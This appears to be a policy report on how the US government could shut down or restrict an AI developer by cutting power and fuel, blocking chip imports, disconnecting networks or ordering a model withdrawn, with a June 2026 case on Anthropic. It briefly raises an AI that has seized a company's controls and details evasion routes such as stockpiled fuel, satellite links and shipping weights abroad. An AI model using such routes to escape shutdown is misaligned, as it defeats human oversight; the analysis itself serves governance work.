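Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals because they settle who may order a shutdown but not how anyone would carry it out. According to DW, a "kill switch" bill that Representative Ted Lieu supports would have the affected company disable or slow its own systems, and involves no physical switch. Such a law could work well against a company that still controlled its AI, but it would be of little use against an AI that had taken over the company's controls.

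### When the target is a company

The white paper does not cover disobedient owners. It sets aside misuse by people and ordinary failures because both "have owners who can be ordered to act". A disobedient owner is an easier problem for the government in several respects. An AI that needs only modest computing power can run at many small sites, but a leading developer trains its models at a few enormous ones with known addresses. The government can also act more slowly, because a company cannot copy 300 megawatts of chips to another building overnight. Managers have homes, savings and careers to lose, and a judge can fine or jail them for defying an order.

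Unlike a rogue AI, a company has legal rights and can pay lawyers to enforce them. A developer that learns of a disconnection order can ask a judge that same day to suspend it, and the utility may be glad to wait for the ruling. If a state commission must first give 30 days' notice, the developer has a month to fill its fuel tanks and move its most important work to another state. Each site in another utility's territory must be disconnected separately. If the developer rents space in a cloud company's data center, disconnecting the building also cuts off the other tenants, so an order to the cloud company would be more precise.

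For these reasons, cutting a company's power makes most sense as a way to enforce an order, probably from a court, that its managers have already refused to obey. The legal doubts that Colgan and colleagues raise matter less by then, since the judge's order can also name the utility.

### How long backup power lasts

Reserve time, R, depends on the stored fuel, the rate at which the generators burn it and the rate at which trucks replace it:

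R = V ÷ (kL − q)

How long a data center can run on diesel generators depends on its stored fuel, its load, the fuel burned per megawatt-hour and the fuel delivered each hour. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. Suppose a 300-megawatt data center has enough generators to carry its whole load and stores 1,008,000 gallons. At full load it burns 21,000 gallons an hour, or 504,000 a day, so without deliveries it can run for two days.

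| Situation | Load (MW) | Burned per day (gallons) | Delivered per day (gallons) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, no deliveries | 300 | 504,000 | 0 | 2 days |
| Full load, half the fuel replaced | 300 | 504,000 | 252,000 | 4 days |
| Generators for only half the site | 150 | 252,000 | 0 | 4 days |
| One-tenth of the load | 30 | 50,400 | 0 | 20 days |
| Full load, all fuel replaced | 300 | 504,000 | 504,000 | No limit from fuel |

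These figures are illustrative. Some training centers have few generators because a training run can resume from a saved copy after an interruption. Standby generators break down more often when they run for weeks, so the longer times in the table are optimistic.

The row for one-tenth of the load matters most for a developer with very capable AI. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training one. In this example, a developer that stopped training and cut off its customers could run its best model on its own problems for 20 days. A government that only wants to stop training succeeds as soon as the developer makes that choice, but one that wants to stop all use of the model has to wait much longer or cut off the site in some other way.

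A developer could store enough fuel for a longer outage, but the store would be large and hard to hide from inspectors. At full load, the sixty-day supply in this report's earlier example would take about 30 million gallons, as much as a sizeable commercial fuel terminal holds.

Cutting the grid connection would do little more than inconvenience the developer if fuel deliveries continued. A tanker truck carries about 7,500 gallons, so replacing all the fuel burned at full load takes 67 trucks a day, or one about every 21 minutes. That many deliveries would be hard to hide. Police could stop them by blocking the road to the site, or officials could warn the few local suppliers able to send so many trucks. Blocking the road might be unlawful without a court order, but it would work within hours.

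### Permanent power plants on site

Many new data centers will not depend on the grid for their normal supply. By October 2026, companies had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers, largely to avoid the wait for a grid connection, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Companies will not build all of these plants, but xAI's turbines in Mississippi have shown that the approach works.

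A site with its own gas plant has no utility for the government to instruct, so the legal questions about disconnection hardly matter. The site depends instead on its gas supply. A 300-megawatt plant with ordinary turbines burns about 70 million cubic feet of gas a day. It usually stores none, because a pipeline delivers the gas as the turbines need it. If the pipeline company closes the valve and the turbines cannot switch to diesel, R falls from two days to almost nothing. Trucks could bring liquefied gas, but the site would need about 85 truckloads a day and equipment to turn the liquid back into gas.

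On-site gas may even strengthen the national government's position. A data center that takes gas directly from an interstate pipeline depends on a company that FERC regulates, rather than on a utility that answers mainly to a state. The president can also declare a natural gas emergency and direct supplies toward homes and other essential users. As with electricity, these powers are meant for shortages, and a pipeline company would want legal protection before it cut off a paying customer. The turbines also need air permits, which give regulators another source of leverage.

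Politics can protect a power plant from being shut down better than engineering does. xAI's turbines supply a data center that the Pentagon called critical to national security. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. If the government cut the power to such a site, it would also cut off its own weapons systems.

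A developer could avoid fuel deliveries by using solar panels and batteries, but supplying 300 megawatts around the clock would take at least 1,200 megawatts of panels, covering roughly 6,000 to 10,000 acres. A nuclear reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, which would extend R across most of the short run. But it would also put the site under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can order a reactor to shut down immediately on safety grounds.

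## Chip imports, replacement and growth of the fleet

A data center with secure power still needs chips, and nearly all of the best AI chips come from factories abroad. If the US government blocked these imports, a developer could keep working for years on the chips it already had, but it would fall behind its rivals within months.

### From design to data center

American companies design most AI chips. The research group Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia designs its chips with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, then sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that takes about three months to make the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American company Micron make the memory. TSMC joins processor and memory in a single package,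 mostly in Taiwan. Its Arizona plant also makes some Nvidia processors, but little of this packaging happens in the United States. Other manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico, and cloud companies install the servers.

Most of these chips end up in American data centers, and the US government can interfere at several points along the way.

| Power | Who has to comply | Onset delay (D) | Can it single out one developer? |
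|---|---|---|---|
| Customs detention | The importer, often a server maker or cloud company | Days | Only if officials know whose servers they are |
| Tariff | Everyone who imports the product | About nine months for the 2026 chip tariff, less to widen it | Only through exemptions |
| IEEPA order | Anyone handling property with a foreign interest | Hours to days | Yes |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Suppliers in the United States | Up to three weeks for the supplier's answer | Indirectly, by moving other buyers ahead |
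| Export controls on chipmaking tools | American toolmakers | Days, though plants can run on for weeks or months | No |
| Order to a cloud company | The cloud company | Hours to days | Yes |

Customs officers can hold a shipment while they check whether it may enter. If they reach no decision within 30 days, the law treats the goods as refused, and the importer can protest and then sue. Each shipment matters more now because servers have become so expensive. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), a technology trade group's analysis, finds that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose about three and a half times.

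Detaining imported hardware is still a poor way to target one developer. Developers such as Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so the importer named on the customs form is usually another company. If customs officers held servers meant for Anthropic, Amazon could give Anthropic others from its own stock.

### Tariffs and their exemptions

In January 2026, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (The White House, 2026). The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. The department began its investigation in April 2025.

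The tariff barely affects American AI developers. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as covering goods not intended for use in the United States. Thomson Reuters lists exemptions for chips going to US data centers and for repairs and replacements, among other uses. As a result, importers paid no meaningful tariff on $143.2 billion worth of processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

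The data center exemption may not last. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reports that a Commerce Department review that could end it was due on July 1 and had not appeared by late August. In October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review. It calculates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6 percent tax on building a data center. CCIA is lobbying for a wider exemption, so its forecasts of lost jobs and investment deserve some caution, but the tax figure indicates the rough scale. At that rate, a developer with a fixed construction budget would get about 86.5 percent of the new capacity it had planned. If it had planned for its fleet to grow 2.6-fold a year, it would be only about two months behind after two years.

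The US is preparing a second set of tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. In November, USTR (2026), the president's trade office, ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. According to 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, the office's draft for Taiwan would exempt servers, processors and memory, but power supplies, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately would face a tariff of 15 percent, or up to 25 percent under an alternative plan. The office is taking written comments until January 5, 2027.

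Exemptions give officials more leverage over a single company than the tariff rate does. Thomson Reuters notes that the Commerce Secretary can exempt further uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said that a planned broader chip tariff would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. An official who grants exemptions company by company can also withhold one from a company the government dislikes. A rich developer denied an exemption could still pay the tariff and keep buying. Stopping its imports outright would take something like an IEEPA order, which could block chips in which a Taiwanese company or other foreign owner still had an interest.

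### Pressure on suppliers

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can mark an order as necessary for national defense, and a supplier in the United States generally has to fill it before its ordinary orders. The supplier has 10 or 15 working days to accept, depending on the order's rank. The government could use such an order to hurt a developer without mentioning it. If the government ordered 500,000 chips for the armed forces and national laboratories, Nvidia would have to make other customers wait.

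The act also lets the president control how suppliers distribute a material among civilian buyers, after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Scarcity would be easy to show, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by May. However, Congress has to renew the act periodically. The act also does not bind plants in Taiwan, so priority orders affect who gets the chips more than how many TSMC makes.

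TSMC depends on American equipment, spare parts and software. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used that dependence against the Chinese company Huawei by requiring a license for chips made for it abroad with American technology. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments within about four months. Such a rule would be harder to use against an American developer, because export law covers goods that leave the United States or move between foreign countries. It could cover servers going from Taiwan to a Mexican factory, but it does not easily cover servers flown from Taiwan to Texas. Cutting off TSMC's supplies would stop chips for every American buyer, including the Pentagon's contractors.

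In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, to push them toward domestic suppliers. Those suppliers are also vulnerable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

In the United States, blocking one developer from getting new chips would do little to slow its growth if it could still rent old ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. So a developer with enough money could outbid other users and keep growing for some time. To stop this, the government would have to order cloud companies not to rent the developer any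 more capacity. It could then also order them to take back the capacity the developer was already using.

### How long the installed chips last

Suppose the developer keeps its present chips but can neither buy nor rent more. Its fleet then shrinks only as chips fail or it retires them. If it starts with N₀ chips and loses a share f each year, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N₀(1 − f)^t

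The best-known failure data come from Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. These 220 faults equal 1.34 percent of the number of chips, a rate of about 9 percent a year.

This overstates the losses, because a chip that interrupts training often works again after a restart or a repair. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. But the count excludes network switches and cooling equipment, which a developer under import restrictions might also struggle to replace. A 54-day period also provides little evidence of how five-year-old chips behave.

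More recent public figures mostly concern how long companies expect to use their equipment. In 2025 Amazon shortened its accounting life for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A company that buys the same number of chips each year and retires them all after five years retires a fifth of its fleet annually. But companies usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity, and a developer that couldn't get newer ones would keep the old ones running. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use.

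The table applies three loss rates to a fleet of 100,000 chips. The 3 percent rate assumes that about a third of the faults Meta counted were permanent.

| Share lost each year (f) | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 97,000 | 94,090 | 23 years |
| 9 percent, counting every fault as a loss | 91,000 | 82,810 | 7 years |
| 20 percent, retiring chips at five years old | 80,000 | 64,000 | 3 years |

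Losses would probably speed up as the chips aged, so the longest times are optimistic, but this matters little over two years. The developer could also take working parts from broken servers. If the test is whether the developer can keep operating, its reserve time, R, is longer than the short run for chips but may be two days for diesel.

### Falling behind a growing rival

A rival with normal access to chips keeps adding them. If its fleet multiplies by g each year, its advantage after t years over a developer that started level with it is (g ÷ (1 − f))^t. Current estimates of g depend on what is measured. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew much faster. Running agents depends heavily on how quickly chips move data to and from memory and between one another, and newer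 chips do both faster.

Individual developers have also grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

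In the table, both companies start with 100,000 chips. The cut-off developer loses 9 percent a year and has 82,810 left after two years.

| Growth rate the rival matches | Growth per year | Rival after two years, in today's chips | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing power | 2.6 times | 676,000 | 8 times |
| OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 1,600,000 | 19 times |
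| World capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 2,116,000 | 26 times |

Chip failures account for little of this gap, since the advantage in the first row would still be 6.8 times if no chip ever broke. The rival already has twice as much computing power after eight months at 2.6-fold growth, and after less than six months at fourfold growth.

The cut-off developer may have a short grace period, because chips take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation took a quarter of a year. A developer whose suppliers had three months of deliveries waiting in warehouses could keep expanding its fleet for those three months, unless the government also stopped the suppliers from installing the chips.

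The harm from an eightfold disadvantage is harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of computing power. It also describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models as "not too far behind in quality" even though Chinese companies have far fewer good chips than American ones. But a company close behind the leader can learn a lot from the leader's published work and products, while the leader has no one ahead to learn from. A leading developer that lost access to new chips would probably fall just behind the frontier and find it hard to catch up.

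If the government stopped chip imports for everyone, American developers would keep roughly their current ranking, and foreign rivals would gain on all of them. A general halt would make sense only if officials wanted to slow AI development across the country.

### Better software on the same chips

A fleet of fixed size still becomes more useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation, which frees chips for other work. They train smaller models to imitate larger ones, store numbers with fewer digits, and activate only the parts of a model needed for a given question.

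Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. They based the price on the cheapest model that could reach that score on each test. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

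A developer with a frozen fleet should expect a much smaller gain than 13-fold. Roodman and Bye measured prices, which can fall without any improvement in software. They suggest that a company may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate of decline supports this, since prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Part of the decline also comes from new hardware, which a frozen fleet doesn't get. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Removing that hardware gain reduces the 13-fold figure to about nine-fold, which still includes the effects of competition.

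*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the total fall in AI prices at 5- to 10-fold a year, and at about 3-fold after trying to remove the effects of hardware and competition. Zhu (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Price of Intelligence*. His quality-adjusted price index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so the same money bought about 2.1 times as much as a year earlier. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and so use more computation per task.

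The next table multiplies the 82,810 surviving chips by two years of each gain.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Work the fleet can do after two years, in today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | Price of a completed task | 82,810 |
| 2.1 times | Prices adjusted for quality | About 360,000 |
| 3 times | Algorithms alone | About 745,000 |
| 13 times | Price of a given test score | About 14 million |

The threefold estimate is the most relevant here because it comes closest to isolating the effect of software. On that estimate, a shrinking fleet could do about seven times as much of today's work after two years as the full fleet can do now. Training the more efficient models would use up some of that gain. Customers may also no longer want to pay for a model whose test scores were impressive two years earlier.

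Better software would not close the gap with the rival, which can use it too. If both companies improve threefold a year, the rival's eightfold advantage stays the same. It may grow, since a company with more chips can run more experiments. Only improvements that the cut-off developer makes and keeps secret would narrow the gap. To cancel an eightfold advantage over two years, the developer would have to improve its software nearly three times as much as the rival each year.

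### Checking where chips are and switching them off

Some proposals would put a control inside the chip. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that need an export license, in order to catch smuggling. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

One method uses the speed of light to check how far a chip is from a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine. Officials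 would also learn little from it about a leading American developer, whose data centers are too large to hide.

Remote disabling would matter much more. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed chips that work only while they hold a valid digital license. If each license lasted 30 days and the government refused to renew it, R would be at most 30 days, however much fuel the site had. The government would not have to enter the building or persuade a utility to cut the power.

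Nvidia strongly opposes any such switch. In August 2025 it argued that building one into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. The danger is serious because anyone who stole the signing key could threaten every data center that used the chips, including those serving hospitals and the armed forces. Foreign customers would also have good reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia has been more open to location checks and has developed optional software for them.

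Chips now in use have no such license system, and adding a secure one after manufacture would be difficult. But if every chip sold from today had one and the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would provide only about 12 percent of the total after two years. A developer that the government had already cut off from new chips would still run entirely on old ones, so a remote switch would not affect it.

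## Network disconnection

Developers use networks to serve customers, control machines remotely and move data between sites. If a government cut off a developer's connection to its customers, the developer would lose most of its revenue within minutes. The chips inside a data center could still train a model, because training needs no outside connection.

### The links and who controls them

A private network connects the chips inside a data center. Developers and cloud companies own or lease optical fiber to carry their own traffic between data centers. Data centers reach outside networks through transit providers, which sell access to the whole internet, and through internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic directly to one another.

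Customers reach the service through a domain name such as anthropic.com. A company called a registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com, and users' computers rely on that list to find the service's numerical address. That address often belongs to a content-delivery network such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and forwards requests to the developer. Phone users also need an app, usually from Apple's or Google's store.

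| Link | Who would receive the order | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fiber between sites | Fiber owner, cloud company | Training spread over several sites | Work inside each site, and usually public service |
| Transit and internet exchanges | Carriers, exchange operators, cloud company | Nearly all traffic in and out of a site | Work inside the site |
| Domain name | Registry, or the company that sold the name | Access for anyone who looks up the name | Internal work, and customers who use another name |
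| Content delivery | Cloudflare or a rival | The website and often paid connections | Internal work |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Sales through the cloud company, and possibly the rented chips | Work on the developer's own chips |
| App stores | Apple, Google | New downloads and updates | Installed apps, the website, business customers |

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for about three hours. A developer that lost Cloudflare permanently could switch to a competitor, perhaps within hours if it had prepared. Replacing a host takes longer. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler needed about five weeks to get back online, even though it used only ordinary servers.

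American officials have long seized the domain names of foreign websites. In 2012 federal agents took over bodog.com, a gambling site whose owners had registered the name through a Canadian company, by serving a warrant on the Virginia company that runs .com. Some users can still reach the original site for up to two days after such a change, because computers keep copies of old records. A developer can also move to a domain name with another country's ending and tell its business customers the new address.

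Removal from app stores is the mildest measure in the table. In July 2021, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that had sold shares in New York days earlier. Existing users could still hail rides, but the app stayed out of the stores for about 18 months.

### Section 706 and other American powers

The broadest American power over networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified in *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, which treats radio and wire separately. The president can close any radio station or let a government department take it over after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its condition is stricter than the one for radio, because the president must proclaim a state or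 threat of war involving the United States. The power over wires ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

The wire provision covers "any facility or station for wire communication", so a president could try to use it against one company's lines. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* interprets it as covering the internet. A Senate committee took a similar view in 2010, writing that the president could "shut a network down", according to Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013). A data center is less clearly a facility for wire communication, since it mainly computes. An order to the carriers that serve it would have a stronger legal basis.

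JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president. During the fighting with Iran in spring 2026, a president could easily have proclaimed a state of war. The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because an order to silence a company that sends text to millions of people would bring an immediate free-speech challenge. Judges also have no precedent for applying section 706 to the internet. The fine for a company that disobeys is also small, at most $5,000, although its managers risk a year in prison, or 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

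Congress has not changed the law. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* describes a 2020 bill that would have limited the power, but the bill did not pass. In GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), a researcher on the subject knew of no current effort to reform it.

The app store cases are a better test of what American courts will accept. In 2020 Trump tried to ban downloads of the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, and judges blocked both bans before they took effect. In 2024 Congress passed a law that set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok under Chinese ownership. The Supreme Court upheld it on January 17, 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app the next day. The law applies only to apps that a foreign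 adversary controls, so it would not cover an American developer. But the speed of the removal suggests that private companies will comply within a day once Congress has passed a law and the courts have upheld it.

Colgan and colleagues consider the legal authorities for compelling a network disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both". They also warn that officials would have to reach many private parties to block every path, though a missed path matters much less when the target is a company. Officials might not need the carriers, since an order to the cloud company or the developer would be simpler. The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 involved no carriers.

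### What happened when other countries cut networks

The digital rights group Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). The United States had one shutdown, its first in the group's records. Governments blocked communications platforms 94 times, a record. The figures cover everything from village blackouts to blocks on single apps, and they probably miss some cases because the group relies on news reports, measurements and personal accounts.

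Iran had the longest national internet shutdown of 2026. The government cut off most of the country during mass protests in January, and again when the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the second shutdown from March 1 to May 26, or 86 days. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) puts it at 88 days.

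Iran could cut its networks off from the global internet in January 2026 because a state company runs the main gateway between them and the rest of the world. Networks normally announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks use these announcements to choose a route. Iran left most announcements in place and had the gateway discard the traffic, so the country still looked connected to anyone who monitored only the routes. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that traffic took just over two hours to fall almost to zero.

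At the lowest point of the second shutdown, scans from abroad found about 1 percent of the usual number of Iranian computers. Many of these belonged to the mobile network's core, hosting companies or the state's own backbone. Some had never been behind the gateway, because their traffic ran through foreign networks. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that fake replies from equipment at the gateway caused a sevenfold rise in the count before the shutdown ended. Between the two shutdowns, Iran had allowed access to a list of approved services that included ChatGPT.

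Estimates of the cost differ mainly in which losses they include. Iran's communications minister put direct losses at $35.7 million a day, according to NIAC's *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout*, which would come to about $3.1 billion over 86 days. An industry official quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* gave only $10 to $15 million a day for the digital economy, while a Chamber of Commerce official cited by RFE/RL put indirect damage at $70 to $80 million. ASL19 (2026) shows that multiplying Iran's daily economic output of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4 percent share gives a figure near $40 million. This calculation assumes that the whole digital economy stopped, although Iran has a domestic network meant to keep local services running.

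Networks in the United States connect to foreign ones at many points under different owners, rather than through a single gateway as in Iran. A national shutdown would therefore require orders to many companies. Isolating one developer's data center would require far fewer orders, since only a handful of carriers may serve it.

Blocking a single service is cheaper, but more users get around it. Indonesia blocked xAI's Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children without consent (Berry (2026), *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Users soon evaded the blocks by changing their domain-name settings or using virtual private networks, which route traffic through another country (eWeek (2026), *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*). The blocks still seem to have affected the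 company. Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks and Indonesia after about three, once X, the social network that carries Grok, had added safeguards (The Jakarta Post (2026), *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*). Neither country could reach Grok's data centers, but the US government could send an order directly to their operators.

### Cutting off customers and stopping internal work

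Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $183 million a day, roughly five times the Iranian minister's estimate of his country's direct daily loss. Cutting off public access would stop most of that income almost immediately, but the company could operate on its cash for a long time if its bank accounts stayed open.

A disconnected developer would also have more chips for research. If it had been using 40 percent of its chips to serve customers and 60 percent for research, losing its customers would let it move all its chips to research and increase its research computing by two-thirds. A government that disconnected the company because it feared what the company was building would then have sped up that work.

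If the government cut every link to a data center, engineers could no longer log in from the company's offices, and the site would lose fresh data, outside contractors and any tools that search the web. Training could continue if the data and software were already on site. Meta's engineers rarely had to step in during their 54-day training run, so a small crew living near the site might keep a similar run going for weeks.

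Training spread over several sites is more vulnerable to disconnection because each site works on its own share of the data and the sites must regularly combine their results. For a model with one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one exchange is about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link.

In the table, the chips compute for 10 seconds between exchanges if the sites exchange data after every step, or for 5,000 seconds if they do so every 500 steps. Computing pauses during each exchange.

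| Connection | Time for one exchange | Time lost waiting, sharing every step | Time lost waiting, sharing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fiber, 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 14 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Ordinary fiber, 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 99 percent | 24 percent |
| Drives in a car, six hours away | 6 hours | Over 99 percent | 81 percent |
| Satellite terminal, 40 megabits a second | 4.6 days | Over 99 percent | 99 percent |

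Cutting the private fiber would make ordinary multi-site training impossible, but a developer could adapt by having its sites share updates less often. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, shares updates about every 500 training steps and worked well on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Compressing the updates would also shorten the transfers. If neither approach worked, each site could train alone. A run that used two equal sites would then take about twice as long on one, leaving the other free for different work.

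### Satellite links and foreign hosting

A satellite terminal is too slow for sharing training updates, but it can carry many text replies. If a reply needs 10 kilobytes, a 40-megabit-per-second link could carry 500 replies a second, or about 43 million a day. That would be enough to serve some important customers, and engineers could also use the link to control the machines remotely.

Satellite links have helped people evade shutdowns elsewhere. Aceto and colleagues report that activists had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022. In January 2026, jamming at times caused up to 80 percent data loss in some areas, while others had little or no trouble. In 2025, Thailand twice ordered cuts to internet, phone and electricity service across its border with Myanmar to stop online scammers. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the scam centers switched to Starlink and their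 own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a high markup. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian deputy minister said in September that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut electricity to stop people getting online.

An American developer would get much less protection from Starlink, because its owner, SpaceX, is an American company that needs federal licenses. The government could order SpaceX to disable the terminals, or send police to remove them from a known address. Section 706 makes satellite links easier to close than fiber, because they use radio, which the president can shut down after proclaiming only a national emergency.

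Foreign hosting would be a better way to keep customers. A developer could send a copy of the trillion-parameter model abroad over ordinary fiber in 27 minutes, and many developers already run models in overseas data centers. Iran's shutdown offers some support for this approach, since the Iranian cloud company ArvanCloud stayed reachable from abroad because about 98 percent of the routes to it ran through foreign networks.

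Iran's government had no authority over those networks, but the US government has authority over Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many of the overseas data centers a developer would use. European officials already worry about this authority, and *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) argues that Washington cannot promise allies it will never cut off their access to American AI. A foreign-owned host would be harder for Washington to control, but *The National Security Internet* (Chander 2026) notes that AI systems now need export licenses. Managers who sent the weights abroad without a required license could face prosecution at home. Even a successful move abroad would mainly protect sales, because a host with enough chips to serve customers may have far too few to train the next model.

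## Orders to withdraw or hold back a model

A government can forbid a developer to offer a model without interfering with its power, chips or networks. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, in the clearest use of state power over an AI developer so far. The department did not need a judge, utility or telecom carrier, and Anthropic complied within hours.

### Eighteen days in June

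Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, it needed a license to give either of the two models the letter covered to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil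 penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. A willful violation of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Talks began over the weekend and soon became daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) notes that the permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick's second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

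The onset delay, D, was very short. The date of the government's decision is not public, but the letter arrived only three days after Fable 5's release. The reserve time, R, was zero, because a company can't stockpile permission as it can diesel. The replacement time, S, depended almost entirely on how long officials took to be satisfied.

| Users | D | R | S | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners using Mythos 5 | About 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
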